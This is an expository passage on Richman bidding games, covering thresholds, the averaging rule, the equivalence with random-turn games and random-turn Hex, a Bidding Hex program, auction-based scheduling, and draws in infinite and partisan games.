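The strategy in the proof needs a table of R(v, t), which gets longer as Blue's share approaches the threshold. Avni and colleagues give a fixed rule that needs only the thresholds and each position's distance from b along edges of steepest descent.

Suppose Blue is n steps from b and his share is d above the threshold. He adds d/2ⁿ to the critical bid. If he wins, he doubles the addition for the next bid, and so on until he adds d/2 to the last. These additions total less than d, so he can pay for all of them and reach b.

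If Red wins an auction along the way, she pays Blue the critical bid plus at least his current addition, which is larger than all his earlier additions combined. With three steps to go, for example, he adds d/8 and then d/4, a total of 3d/8, and if Red wins the last auction, she pays him at least d/2 above the critical bid. Each time this happens, Blue starts again from the new position with a surplus that has grown by at least a fixed percentage, so Red can interrupt him only finitely many times before he has enough money to win all the auctions he needs in a row.

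On the row, Blue adds d/4 at far and d/2 at near, and each loop increases his surplus by at least 25%. Starting with $203, he may need ten loops to get past $225, compared with two in the table above. This rule is slower, but he can follow it without calculating any deadlines.

This argument also gives a second proof that the averaging rule has only one solution, because it works with any solution. Suppose there were two solutions, R₁ and R₂, with R₁(v) less than R₂(v) at some position v. If Blue's share of the money were between these values, Blue would have a winning strategy based on R₁ and Red would have one based on R₂, which is impossible because they cannot both win. Lazarus and colleagues point out that the theorems can be proved in this order too.

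### Why the players cannot both stall for ever

At every position, then, one player can force a win unless Blue's share is exactly R(v), in which case the result can depend on ties. No range of budgets lets play go on for ever. Lazarus and colleagues remark that one might have expected such a range, and Develin and Payne also find its absence surprising.

If the players took turns, the row would be a draw whenever Blue moved first from far. He would move to near, Red would move back to far, and neither could do anything else without losing. Under bidding, one of them loses money each time they go round this loop. When Blue starts with $203 and follows the simple plan, he pays Red $100 at far and she pays him at least $103 at near, so she is at least $3 poorer after one loop and can afford only a few.

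The theorem requires a path from every position to b or r. If two positions have arrows only to each other, any number satisfies the averaging rule at both, and neither player can win from either one, however much money they have. The theorem also requires both players to have the same moves, because the uniqueness proof takes the lowest and highest numbers from the same set of successors. In infinite graphs and partisan games, a range of budgets can lead to a draw.

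The theorem applies even if Red has no target of her own and only wants to keep the token away from b. Suppose the token is on near and r is removed from the row, so the token can only move from far to near. Assigning 0 to every position now satisfies the averaging rule, and the rule has only one solution, so Blue's threshold is 0. With $3 out of $300, he bids everything each time the token is on near and nothing when it is on far. To keep the token off b, Red has to pay him at least $3, then $6, $12, $24, $48 and $96. After six payments he has at least $192, and she can no longer outbid him. Avni and Henzinger state the general result that if b is the only target within reach from every position, Blue wins with any positive amount of money.

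## In what sense is optimal play an equilibrium?

A zero-sum game has a value if one player can guarantee a certain payoff and the other can keep that player from getting more. In *Bidding Graph Games with Partially-Observable Budgets*, Avni, Jecker and Žikelić (2022) explain that Blue can guarantee a payoff in a bidding game if he can reveal his strategy in advance and still get at least that much, however Red responds.

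Suppose Blue's payoff is 1 if he wins and 0 if he loses. Above the threshold he has a winning strategy, so he can guarantee 1. Below it Red has one, so she can hold him to 0. If Blue's share of the money is B, the value of position v is therefore:

- 0 if B < R(v);
- 1 if B > R(v).

Plotted against B, the value is a single step at R(v).

### Why any reply will do

In a pure equilibrium, neither player randomises and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If Blue is above the threshold and uses a winning strategy, the players are in a pure equilibrium whatever Red does, because Blue already gets 1, the highest possible payoff, and Red cannot avoid losing by changing her strategy.

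The game therefore has many equilibria, including some in which Red never bids anything. Blue wins in all of them, because if he were getting less than 1 he would switch to his winning strategy.

In this kind of equilibrium, the losing player can use any strategy, even one that fails to exploit a mistake. Suppose Blue has 0.8 in the two-move game and mistakenly bids 0.4. Red then has 0.6 and could win the second auction, but not if her strategy is to bid nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such a strategy, because each player's strategy must be a best reply from every position and every division of the money, including those that only a mistake could produce.

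### Why Blue needs no secrecy

The next table shows who can force a win after the first auction of the two-move game, for several pairs of bids. Blue has 0.8 and Red has 0.2.

| Blue's bid | Red bids 0 | Red bids 0.15 | Red bids 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Blue | Red | Red |
| 0.25 | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 0.4 | Red | Red | Red |

Blue wins in every entry of the row for 0.25, so Red gains nothing by learning that Blue will bid 0.25. The same is true at any position where Blue is above the threshold, because neither of the two conditions behind the averaging rule involves Red's bid. The conditions also cover any tie that Blue concedes.

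Matching pennies has no such row. Suppose Blue wins if the coins match:

| | Red shows heads | Red shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Blue shows heads | Blue | Red |
| Blue shows tails | Red | Blue |

Avni and Murra separate the two cases with a test in which Blue must reveal each choice before Red makes hers. Blue has a winning strategy in the original game exactly when he can win this harder version. In matching pennies, whichever player reveals first loses, so neither has a winning strategy. The best Blue can do in the original game is toss his coin and play whichever side comes up, which wins half the time whatever Red does. Red may know that he is tossing the coin, but she must not see how it landed before she chooses.

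In a Richman game, the player with the winning share passes this test. Kant and Larsson remark that the way the players conduct the bidding therefore does not affect who wins.

### Holding exactly the threshold

The simplest case is a game in which whoever moves first wins. It has one position, with arrows to b and r, and its threshold is 1/2. Suppose each player has $50. If Blue bids less than $50, Red can win by bidding everything. If both bid $50, a coin toss decides the game. Each player can secure at least an even chance by bidding everything, so it is a pure equilibrium for both to do so, and the value is 1/2. If Red gave Blue one cent before the auction, Blue would be certain to win.

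Lazarus and colleagues note that if both players play optimally at the exact threshold, the tosses that break tied bids determine the result. Suppose Blue has exactly R(v) and both players make the critical bid x. If Blue wins the toss, he pays x and moves to the lowest successor, u, which leaves him with R(v) − x = R(u). If Red wins, she pays him x and moves to the highest successor, w, which leaves him with R(v) + x = R(w). Either way he again has exactly the threshold, so another toss decides the next move.

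Red can't improve her chances by bidding anything other than x. If she bids more, she leaves Blue above the threshold. If she bids less, Blue gets the move for certain instead of half the time. The same reasoning applies to Blue's bid.

A coin toss therefore decides who makes each move, and Blue wins with probability 1 − R(v), as in the random-turn game. At position f in the earlier example, where the threshold is 7/16, he wins with probability 9/16 if he has exactly 7/16 of the money. This is the only budget at which the Richman value also gives his expected payoff.

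A different tie rule would change that payoff. If Blue won all ties, $50 against $50 would be enough for him to win the first-mover game outright.

### Not knowing the opponent's money

To work out his share, Blue has to know how much money Red has. Lazarus and colleagues show that he can manage without this information. They define his safety ratio as the share he has divided by the share he needs. If he has B dollars and there are T dollars in the game,

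safety ratio = B / (T · R(v)).

Blue is winning if this ratio is above 1, but he can't calculate it without knowing T. He therefore plays as if it were exactly 1, which would make the total B/R(v) dollars. The critical bid for that total is

X = (R(v) − R⁻(v)) B / R(v),

where R⁻(v) is the lowest threshold among the successors of v.

At each position, Blue bids a fixed fraction of his own money. In the two-move game, he bids one third at the start and everything at the halfway point. With $80, he bids $26.67 and then his remaining $53.33. He wins whenever Red starts with less than $26.67, which covers every case in which he could force a win if he knew her budget.

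To prove that the safety ratio never falls, Lazarus and colleagues check both results of an auction:

- If Blue wins, he has B − X left, which equals B · R(u)/R(v). His money and the threshold have both changed by the factor R(u)/R(v), so the ratio stays the same. (If u is the target b, he has won.)
- If Red wins, she pays at least X. Since R(v) − R(u) = R(w) − R(v), Blue now has at least B · R(w)/R(v). If Red moves to w, his money has grown by at least as large a factor as the threshold. If she moves anywhere else, the threshold is no higher than R(w), so the ratio is at least as good for him.

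The safety ratio at r is at most 1, so if it starts above 1, the token never reaches r. Blue therefore wins on a graph without cycles.

### When Blue has to win a toss

On a graph with cycles, this strategy wins with probability 1, but Blue could play for ever if he lost every toss. Suppose the token is at far on the row r, far, near, b, and Blue has $203 to Red's $97. He bids half his money, $101.50, which Red can't match, and moves the token to near. There he bids all of his remaining $101.50, and Red matches it. If she wins the toss, she pays him $101.50 and moves the token back to far, where he has $203 again. She has to win a toss on every loop, so her chance of lasting ten loops is 1 in 1,024.

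Red can't avoid the tosses by bidding more. Suppose she bids $102 at near, leaving Blue with $203.50. He reasons that if he was winning at near, he had more than a third of the money, so the total is less than 3 × $101.50, or $304.50. His share is now more than 203.5/304.5, or about 0.668, which is above the threshold of 2/3 at far. He therefore knows he has a surplus of at least a known size and can use the deadline strategy to win within a fixed number of moves. This works even if Red has less money than he assumes, because a richer opponent could make any bid that a poorer one can.

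Lazarus and colleagues give a graph on which no strategy lets Blue avoid the tosses. The graph contains a loop with one exit, which leads to a position where the next move reaches b or r. All these positions have a threshold of 1/2, so the critical bid inside the loop is zero.

Suppose Blue has $100 and knows only that Red has less. He wants to leave the loop and bid everything in the last auction. But if he bids $2 for the exit and Red started with $99, he enters the last auction with $98 against her $101 and loses. Any positive bid carries this risk because Red might have almost as much money as he does, so he has to bid zero. Red can also bid zero, and she keeps the token in the loop for as long as she wins the tosses. If Blue knew that she had $99, he could safely bid 40 cents and would not have to rely on the tosses.

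Blue may instead know how likely each of Red's possible budgets is. Avni and colleagues prove that the value is then the probability that the two budgets put him above the threshold. Suppose he has $80 in the two-move game and Red is equally likely to have $20, $25 or $30. He needs more than three times her money, so he wins in the first two cases and the value is 2/3. He can achieve this by bidding as if Red has $25, the larger of the two budgets he can beat, because the same plan also wins if she has $20. His safety-ratio bid of $26.67 does equally well here, and he can calculate it without knowing the probabilities.

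### Goals that are not opposed

Players can also bid for moves in games where some results are better than others for both of them. For example, two people could divide a collection of objects by bidding for the right to decide who gets each one. In *Bidding Games and Efficient Allocations*, Meir, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2013) study such games by giving every end position two payoffs, so that (5, 2) means 5 for Blue and 2 for Red. What one player can guarantee no longer determines what the other gets, so Meir, Kalai and Tennenholtz look for subgame-perfect equilibria. The value of a zero-sum game is a special case of an equilibrium payoff.

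They assume that the graph has no cycles, that both players have the same moves, that Blue wins ties and that bids are multiples of some small unit. Under these conditions a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists. The proof works backwards from the end positions. At each position and for each division of the money, both bids start at zero, and a player who would do better by outbidding the other raises. Bids never come down again after the first raise, and there are finitely many of them, so the raising stops at a pair of equilibrium bids. (With real-number bids and a tie rule that varies between positions, even a zero-sum game may have no equilibrium.)

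Different equilibria can now give different payoffs. In one example, each player starts with half the money. The first mover can end the game with payoffs (2, 2) or continue to position x. From x, the next mover can end it at (5, 5) or continue to y, where the last auction decides between (9, 1) and (1, 9).

In one equilibrium both players bid zero at the start, and the game ends at (5, 5). In another, both bid everything. Blue wins the tie but has no money left, so if he continued to x he would end up with 1. He therefore stops at (2, 2). Red can't bid any higher, and lowering Blue's bid would not help him, because Red would then win the auction and stop at (2, 2) for the same reason.

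Meir and colleagues rank equilibria by the size of the bids, starting with the positions nearest the end. They prove that one equilibrium ranks below all the others and call it the Bottom Equilibrium. In this example it leads to (5, 5). They consider it the most natural equilibrium, partly because players want to keep money for later auctions. If the players bid in auctions where the price rises in small steps, rather than by sealed bids, the Bottom Equilibrium is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with at most two moves from each position.

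For these two-choice games, they prove that the Bottom Equilibrium has three properties, provided the money comes in small enough units:

- A player who starts with a larger share never gets a worse result.
- The result is always Pareto-efficient, which means that no other end position is better for both players.
- Every Pareto-efficient result occurs for some division of the money.

To guarantee an efficient equilibrium, the number of units has to grow exponentially with the length of the game. Meir and colleagues construct examples with no efficient equilibrium in which the game can last k moves and there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁻¹ units in total. When bids can be any real number, there is an equilibrium that gives the same results as the Bottom Equilibrium does when units are very small.

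All three properties can fail when a position has more than two moves. If the only auction is over (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), the winner picks the outcome that gives him 3, so the compromise (2, 2) never occurs. In a worse example, the first mover chooses between (1, 8), (2, 1) and a position x. From x, the game ends at (10, 7) if Blue has at least 3/4 of the money and at (0, 9) otherwise. If Blue starts with all the money, he moves to x for free and the players get (10, 7).

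With 0.2 of the money, Red will take (1, 8) if she wins the first auction. Blue can prevent this only by bidding at least 0.2, which leaves him with too little to win from x. He therefore settles for (2, 1). Both players do worse than when Red had no money, and her payoff drops from 7 to 1.

Thresholds still guarantee each player a minimum outcome in these games. Suppose two people bid over three objects, one after another, so there are eight possible allocations. Blue has half the money. He can treat his three least preferred allocations as losses and the other five as wins, and play as if Red wanted him to lose. Each position has two successors, and its threshold is the ordinary average of theirs, so the threshold at the start is the proportion of allocations that count as losses, 3/8. Blue has more than that, so he can avoid all three. Meir and colleagues prove this in general for games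 in which every line of play has the same length and every position offers two moves. In any subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game, a player with a given percentage of the money gets an outcome at least as good as that percentage of all possible outcomes.

With three or more players, a single budget threshold may not determine whether a player can win. Avni and Murra consider games in which the winning bidder divides the payment equally among the others. In one of their examples, Blue has 3 of the 11 coins and must win one of two auctions against two allied opponents. He loses if they have 4 coins each but wins if one of them has all 8. They still prove that a pure equilibrium always exists under suitable tie rules when bids are whole numbers and each player has a goal that is either met or not.

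An equilibrium assumes that the players know one another's goals. Almagor, Avni and Ewaied (2026) drop this assumption in *Analyzing the Interaction of Optimal Strategies in Mean-Payoff Bidding Games*. Their games never end, and each player wants a high average reward per move. Each player knows only their own rewards and uses a strategy that is optimal against an opponent trying to minimise those rewards. In one example, these strategies guarantee each player only an average of at least 0. When one player, Blue, meets an opponent whose interests are partly compatible with his, both average 0.5. Against another opponent, who disagrees with him at every decision, Blue averages 0.411 and the opponent 0.47.

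## Why does the auction give the same values as a coin toss?

To be sure of winning two auctions in a row, Blue needs more than 3/4 of the money. If a fair coin chose the mover instead, the probability that he would fail to win two tosses in a row is also 3/4. For n moves in a row, the threshold is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is also the probability that he loses at least one of n tosses.

At every position v of a finite Richman game, R(v) is the probability that Red wins from v if a fair coin decides who makes each move and both players move as well as they can. Payne and Robeva (2008), in *Artificial intelligence for Bidding Hex*, credit David Richman with discovering this and call it Richman's Theorem. They write that one would expect a low threshold to go with a high chance of winning, but that the exact relation is still surprising.

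### The proof

Let q(v) be Red's probability of winning the random-turn game from v. It is 0 at b and 1 at r. From any other position, Blue wins the toss half the time and moves to the successor u where q is lowest. Red wins it the other half and moves to the successor w where q is highest. So

q(v) = ½ (q(u) + q(w)).

This is the averaging rule, with the same values at the two targets. On a finite graph the rule has only one solution, so q(v) = R(v).

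If the graph has cycles, we also need to know that the game ends. We can prove this using the deadlines from the earlier proof. Let p(v, t) be the probability with which Blue can reach b within t moves. Then 1 − p(v, t) has the same starting values as R(v, t), 0 at b and 1 everywhere else, and follows the same formula, so the two are equal. By playing for a distant enough deadline, Blue can win with a probability as close to 1 − R(v) as he likes. Similarly, Red can reach r within t moves with probability R′(v, t), which approaches R(v) as t grows. The two limits add up to 1, so neither player can do better, and the probability of a draw is zero.

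Lazarus and colleagues give this argument in a few lines. They describe R(v, t) as Red's chance of winning within t moves, but with their starting values it is the chance that Red has won or the game is still in progress after t moves.

On the row r, far, near, b, Blue can force a win from far within six moves if he has more than 43/64 of the money, and Red can if Blue has less than 42/64. With coin tosses, Blue reaches b within six moves with probability 21/64, and Red reaches r with probability 42/64. The game is still going with probability 1/64, which equals the gap between the two bounds in the auction. This probability halves with every move because only one result of each toss keeps the token between the targets.

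### Where the two halves come from

The ½ in the random-turn game comes from the fair coin. In the auction it comes from the payment, because at any given price Blue gains as much money by losing the bid as he pays by winning it.

A bet like the one on the World Series connects the auction to the coin toss. Suppose a bettor on the random-turn game wants to finish with $1 if Red wins and nothing if Blue wins, using only even-odds bets on single tosses. Fair bets don't change the average amount of money a bettor has, so the bettor must start with exactly Red's probability of winning, in dollars. The correct stake on each toss is the critical bid. In the auction, if Blue starts with exactly the threshold and both players always make the critical bid, his money changes just as the bettor's does for the same sequence of moves. Red acts as the bookmaker, since she pays Blue when she moves and he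 pays her when he moves.

If the winning bid went to a bank, Blue would gain nothing by losing an auction, and this argument would fail. Avni and Henzinger report that, under that rule, no match between auction values and coin-toss values is known for games with two targets.

### A bidding game, a random-turn game and a random walk

We can also remove the players' choices. In a random walk, the token keeps moving to a successor chosen uniformly at random until it reaches a target. The next table compares the three processes on the graph from the earlier example, with the token starting at f.

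| Position | Successors | Threshold in the bidding game | Red's chance in the random-turn game | Chance that a random walk ends at r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | b, r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| d | b, c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| e | c, d, r | 5/8 | 5/8 | 7/12 |
| f | d, e | 7/16 | 7/16 | 5/12 |

The walk's chance first differs from the threshold at e, the only position with three successors. The chance there is the average of 1/2 (at c), 1/4 (at d) and 1 (at r). The players never choose c, because Blue prefers d and Red prefers r, so the threshold is the average of 1/4 and 1. Because of this difference, the two values also differ at f.

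Adding useless moves would widen the gap. If ten more arrows led from e to copies of c, neither player would use them, so the threshold would stay at 5/8, but the walk's chance of ending at r would fall to about 0.52.

A function is harmonic if its value at each point is the average of its values at all the neighbouring points. The last column is harmonic, and Lazarus and colleagues describe thresholds as a curious variant that averages only the highest and lowest neighbouring values. When no position has more than two successors, these are the only values, so all three columns agree. The players still choose their moves, but they always want different ones, so each successor is equally likely.

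The numbers agree, but under best play chance affects the result of the bidding game only when Blue has exactly the threshold. A strategy for the random-turn game is also not enough for the bidding game, where a player must choose a bid as well as a successor. At both c and d, for example, Blue's best move is to b, but the critical bid is 1/2 at c and 1/4 at d. Avni and Henzinger point out that in games with targets the thresholds determine both the move and the bid, but that finding the right bids is much harder when the payoff is a long-run average.

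### Random-turn Hex

Hex is a board game that Piet Hein invented in 1942 and John Nash invented again in 1948. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagons, usually 11 by 11. Blue wins by joining two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of blue stones, and Red wins by joining the other two sides with red ones. On a full board, exactly one player has a winning chain, so there are no draws. Nash proved that the first player can always win, but his proof does not provide a strategy.

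Hex is much easier to analyse when a coin toss decides who makes each move. In *Random-Turn Hex and Other Selection Games*, Peres, Schramm and colleagues proved that when both players play optimally, Blue's probability of winning equals the probability that he would have a winning chain if every empty hexagon were coloured at random.

In the proof, Red plays an optimal strategy and Blue copies it: whenever he wins a toss, he takes the hexagon Red would have taken. Each hexagon then goes to whoever wins the toss for it, so the final board is a random colouring. Blue can therefore win at least as often as he would on a randomly coloured board. Red can copy Blue in the same way, so the same is true for her. Their chances of winning on a randomly coloured board add up to 1, so neither player can do better.

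It also follows that both players want the same hexagon. For any empty hexagon, Blue's present chance of winning is the average of his chance if he gets it and his chance if Red gets it. Getting the hexagon would therefore raise Blue's chance by as much as losing it to Red would lower it, so the hexagon that helps Blue most is also the one that would help Red most. It is also the hexagon most likely to be pivotal in a random full colouring, meaning that changing its colour would change the winner. *Stake-governed tug-of-war and the biased infinity Laplacian* (2022) describes play between two such opponents as revealing an unknown random colouring in an optimised order.

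The theorem covers every game in which players pick items from a set until none are left and the result depends only on who has which items. Peres and colleagues give the example of two captains choosing baseball teams. Each captain must think hard about every pick, because the opponent can exploit a mistake. Yet the finished teams look no different, on average, from teams chosen at random. If only two players can pitch, and a team without a pitcher always loses, both captains try to choose the pitchers first, and half the time the same captain gets both.

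### A program that bids at Hex

In Hex the players place stones of different colours, so the game is partisan. An extra stone never hurts the player who owns it, so no position is zugzwang. The averaging rule still applies if we take the lowest threshold over Blue's moves and the highest over Red's. Payne and Robeva state Richman's Theorem in this form for finite games without cycles, and they used it to write a program that plays Bidding Hex.

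The program needs a bid as well as a move. For an empty hexagon H, let L be the probability that H has the loser's colour when the rest of the board is filled at random. In any such colouring, H is not pivotal, since giving the winner another hexagon would leave the winner unchanged. Switching the colour of H turns this colouring into one where H has the winner's colour and is still not pivotal. The colourings in which H is not pivotal therefore come in pairs, and H has the loser's colour in exactly one of each pair. So

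- the probability that H is not pivotal is 2L;
- the probability that H is pivotal is 1 − 2L.

The second probability is the difference H makes to Blue's chance of winning. For the best hexagon, this equals the gap between the highest and lowest thresholds one move later. The critical bid is half that gap, or ½ − L.

To choose a move, the program fills in the board at random many times and counts how often each hexagon has the loser's colour. It selects the hexagon with the lowest count and bids a fraction ½ − L of all the chips in the game, rounded down, where L is the share of fillings in which that hexagon has the loser's colour. For example, if L is 40% and each player started with 100 chips, the program bids 10% of the 200 chips, or 20. If the bid loses, the program collects the chips the opponent bid and lets the opponent move.

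A moderately fast desktop computer in 2008 could check about 50,000 fillings of an 11-by-11 board per second. Payne and Robeva report that checking a few hundred thousand fillings per move was enough to beat the best human players consistently, and that the program was undefeated against people. This record does not measure how close the program comes to perfect play, and Develin and Payne say they could not prove that its strategy approaches the best one.

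David Wilson, one of the mathematicians who solved random-turn Hex, had already written a program, Hexamania, for the coin-toss version. According to Payne and Robeva, it beat a skilled human more than half the time, but people won fairly often by winning most of the tosses. The bidding program finds its moves by a similar method, but its opponents cannot rely on luck because bidding replaces the coin toss.

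### Auctions at some positions only

In June 2026, Asadi and colleagues extended the equivalence to games in which the players bid at some positions but not at others. Each remaining position has an owner, who chooses the next move there without paying. The thresholds follow three rules:

- at a position Blue owns, the threshold is the lowest among its successors;
- at a position Red owns, it is the highest;
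- at an auction position, the averaging rule applies.

These generalized bidding games correspond to simple stochastic games, which computer scientists have studied since the early 1990s. In a simple stochastic game, Blue chooses the move at some positions, Red chooses it at others, and at the rest a coin toss sends the token to one of two successors.

If every auction position has exactly two successors, the translation leaves the graph unchanged. We replace each auction with a coin toss between the same two successors, and Blue's threshold in the auction game equals 1 minus his probability of winning the coin-toss game. Conversely, we can replace each coin toss with an auction.

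When an auction position has more successors, the translation first adds two new positions, one owned by each player. The auction decides only which of the two the token visits, and that position's owner then chooses among all the original successors. At e in the earlier graph, Blue's new position has threshold 1/4, because he would move to d, and Red's has threshold 1, because she would move to r. Their average is 5/8, as before. Replacing the auction with a coin toss gives exactly a turn in a random-turn game. The graph grows only in proportion to its original size.

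The older equivalence covered only games in which the players bid for every move. Under the new one, every simple stochastic game has a matching bidding game, so a program that solves either kind can solve the other. The new equivalence also handles tic-tac-toe more faithfully. In a symmetric game both players can use every arrow, so the player of noughts could place a cross. With owned positions, the auction decides who plays next, and each player then places only their own symbol.

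Asadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which Blue must keep the token away from an unsafe position forever. From an auction position, the token can move to a position Blue owns, where he can keep it safe indefinitely, or to one Red owns, from which she can send it to the unsafe position. Blue therefore needs to win only one auction, and his threshold is 1/2. With a coin toss, he would keep the token safe with probability 1/2.

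Now suppose the players bid at every position of the same graph. The token can get from any position to any other, so Red can force it to the unsafe position with any positive amount of money, as in the earlier case where only one target was within reach. Blue can no longer prevent this without holding all the money. If instead every position had an owner, money wouldn't matter and each position would be a win for one player.

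### Two goals on one route

These thresholds can be used to plan a route that must meet two goals. Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan work through a small example in *Auction-Based Scheduling* (2023), which we can picture as a robot that must visit a blue flag and a red flag. From the start, the robot can go to a left or a right junction. The left junction leads to a place with both flags or to one with only a blue flag. The right junction leads to a place with only a blue flag or to one with only a red flag.

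One program, Blue, tries to reach a blue flag, and another, Red, tries to reach a red one. They bid for control of each step, and their thresholds are:

| Position | Share Blue needs | Share Red needs |
|---|---|---|
| Left junction | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right junction | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Start | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The shares the two programs need at the start add up to 3/4, so the designer can give both more than they need, such as 0.35 for Blue and 0.65 for Red. Blue bids 0.25 first. Red bids nothing, because both junctions are equally good for reaching a red flag. Blue pays Red 0.25 and sends the robot left, which guarantees a blue flag. Red now has 0.9, bids 0.5 and sends the robot to the place with both flags.

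Fixed turns can fail on the same map. If Red chose the direction at the start and Blue chose at the junctions, Blue could stop at a place with only a blue flag, because its goal doesn't favor the place with both flags. The auction gives control to the program that needs it more. The designer can also replace one program without changing the other, as long as the thresholds still add up to less than 1.

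Avni and Murra mention a related method that chooses the program at random for each step and achieves all the goals with probability 1. They also extend the auction method to three or more goals, using whole-number bids.

The condition on the thresholds can fail even when a suitable route exists. Suppose the left junction leads to a place with both flags or to one with none, while the right junction leads to one flag or the other. Each program then needs more than half the money at the start, which they can't both have. Avni and colleagues solve this by letting each program assume that the other won't make moves that are useless for the other's own goal. Neither program would choose the place without flags, so both thresholds at the start fall to 1/4. They prove that the method always works with such an assumption if the two goals are compatible and no position has more than two successors.

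Asadi and colleagues suggest giving one program permanent control of some positions. The effect depends on which positions are chosen. In the first example, giving Blue the start lowers Blue's threshold from 1/4 to 0 and leaves Red's at 1/2. In the example with an empty place, giving Blue the left junction lowers Blue's threshold from 1/2 to 1/4 but raises Red's from 1/2 to 3/4, so the sum is still 1. Red's threshold rises because Red must allow for the possibility that Blue will choose the empty place.

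This leads to what they call the threshold repair problem, which is to decide whether we can lower Blue's threshold to a given level by handing over at most k auction positions. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

The proof uses a well-known problem called vertex cover, in which the task is to choose at most k points in a diagram of points joined by lines so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. In the game built from a diagram, Red picks a line and Blue then picks one of its two ends. The players hold one auction at the point Blue picked, and the winner moves to b or r.

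A point's threshold is 0 if it belongs to Blue and 1/2 otherwise. If each line has an end that belongs to Blue, he can pick that end, so his threshold at the start is 0. If some line has no such end, Red picks that line and Blue's threshold stays at 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 1/4 therefore requires a solution to the puzzle. On a triangle, for example, Blue needs two points to be certain of winning, because if he has only one, Red can pick the opposite side.

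## When can neither player force a win?

In a finite symmetric game, each position has one threshold. Blue can force a win if his share of the money is above it, and Red can if Blue's share is below it. In other games, a position can have two thresholds, a “win” threshold above which Blue can force a win and a lower one above which he can avoid losing. If Blue's share lies between them, neither player can force a win. This can happen in games with infinitely many positions and in partisan games, even if no end position is a draw.

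### The share to win and the share not to lose

Both numbers come from the earlier proof with deadlines. As the deadline t grows, R(v, t) comes down towards the share Blue needs to force a win, and R′(v, t) rises towards the share he needs to avoid losing:

R′(v, 0) ≤ R′(v, 1) ≤ … ≤ R′(v) ≤ R(v) ≤ … ≤ R(v, 1) ≤ R(v, 0).

We can call R(v) the upper threshold and R′(v) the lower threshold. If Blue's share is between the two, the game is a draw, because Blue can avoid losing by calculating his critical bids from R′ and Red can avoid losing by calculating hers from R.

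In *Endgames in bidding chess*, Larsson and Wästlund express the same limits as Red's share of the money. The lower value, 1 − R(v), is the share Red needs to avoid losing, and the upper value, 1 − R′(v), is the share she needs to force a win. In the random-turn game, the lower value is Blue's best chance of winning and the upper value is his best chance of not losing.

Drawn endings also create a gap between the upper and lower thresholds. A drawn end position has an upper threshold of 1 and a lower threshold of 0, because neither player can win from it with any amount of money. The averaging rule carries this gap back to earlier positions, as in tic-tac-toe.

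### A token that can run away

Lazarus and colleagues mentioned in 1996 that the two thresholds differ on certain infinite graphs, and *Combinatorial games under auction play* gave an example in 1999. Larsson and Wästlund later pointed out in *Endgames in bidding chess* that the thresholds in that example are irrational, which the 1999 authors seem to have overlooked. The correct formula is

r(k) = (√5 − 1)ᵏ / 2ᵏ⁺¹,

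or half the kth power of (√5 − 1)/2, which is about 0.618.

Such numbers arise, for example, in a game with positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. From 0, a player can move to b or r. From any other position k, a player can move to k − 1 or k + 2. Neither player can win until the token reaches 0, where the last auction decides the game.

The threshold at 0 is 1/2. To find the lower thresholds elsewhere, we can try numbers of the form xᵏ/2. The averaging rule then requires

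2xᵏ = xᵏ⁻¹ + xᵏ⁺²,

which simplifies to x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, or (x − 1)(x² + x − 1) = 0. One solution is x = 1, which puts 1/2 at every position. The other solution between 0 and 1 is x = (√5 − 1)/2, which gives r(k). The averaging rule therefore has more than one solution on this graph. The lower threshold is the smallest solution, r(k), and since the two players have equal prospects, the upper threshold is 1 − r(k).

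| Position | Share Blue needs to avoid losing | Share Blue needs to force a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.809 |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.927 |

Suppose the token is on 1 and there is $1,000 in the game. To avoid losing, Blue bids about $191 and, if he wins the auction, moves to 3. There he bids $73 to move to 5, then $28 to move to 7, and so on. The payments shrink so quickly that they never total more than $309, so if Blue starts with more than that, he can keep moving away from 0 forever. If Red outbids him at the start and moves to 0, she must pay him at least $191. He then has more than $500 and wins the last auction. Red can keep away from 0 in the same way, so if each player has $500, neither can force the other to return there.

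The draw depends on how far the token can move in one turn. If players could move only one step in either direction, the threshold would be 1/2 everywhere and the richer player would win, even though the graph would still be infinite. Step length also matters in the random-turn game. With steps of equal length, a player who always moves towards 0 eventually gets there with probability 1. If the opponent can move two steps away at a time, the probability of ever getting from 1 to 0 is only about 0.618. From 0, the player has an even chance of winning the last toss, so the overall chance of winning is about 0.309.

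According to Develin and Payne, the 1999 paper shows that in an infinite game the upper threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, and the lower threshold any number between 0 and the upper one, so the gap between them can be any size.

A finite game cannot have irrational thresholds, even if it is partisan. To prove this, Larsson and Wästlund choose one move for each player at every position and suppose that those moves are all best. The averaging rule then becomes a set of linear conditions with rational coefficients, so the smallest and largest numbers that satisfy them are rational. A finite game allows only finitely many such choices, so the smallest and largest solutions overall are rational too.

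### A standoff between players with different moves

A partisan game still has a single threshold at every position if positions never repeat and no ending is a draw. Bhat and Payne prove Richman's Theorem for such games in a few lines. If positions can repeat, the averaging rule may have several solutions, because Blue's lowest threshold and Red's highest come from different sets of moves.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the token is at a position we can call the standoff, where whoever wins the auction may either pass, which leaves the token where it is, or attack. An attacker wins the game by winning the next two auctions, and loses it if the opponent wins either of them. The threshold is therefore 3/4 after Blue attacks and 1/4 after Red attacks.

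If the threshold at the standoff is 0.6, Blue's best move is to pass, because he would need 0.75 after attacking. Red's best move is also to pass, because Blue would need only 0.25 after her attack. Both moves lead to 0.6, and so does their average. The same is true of every number from 1/4 to 3/4, so the averaging rule doesn't determine the threshold. The thresholds with deadlines approach the two ends of this range:

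| Moves allowed | Share above which Blue can force a win | Share below which Red can force a win |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 13/16 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 25/32 | 7/32 |
| 6 | 49/64 | 15/64 |
| No limit | 3/4 | 1/4 |

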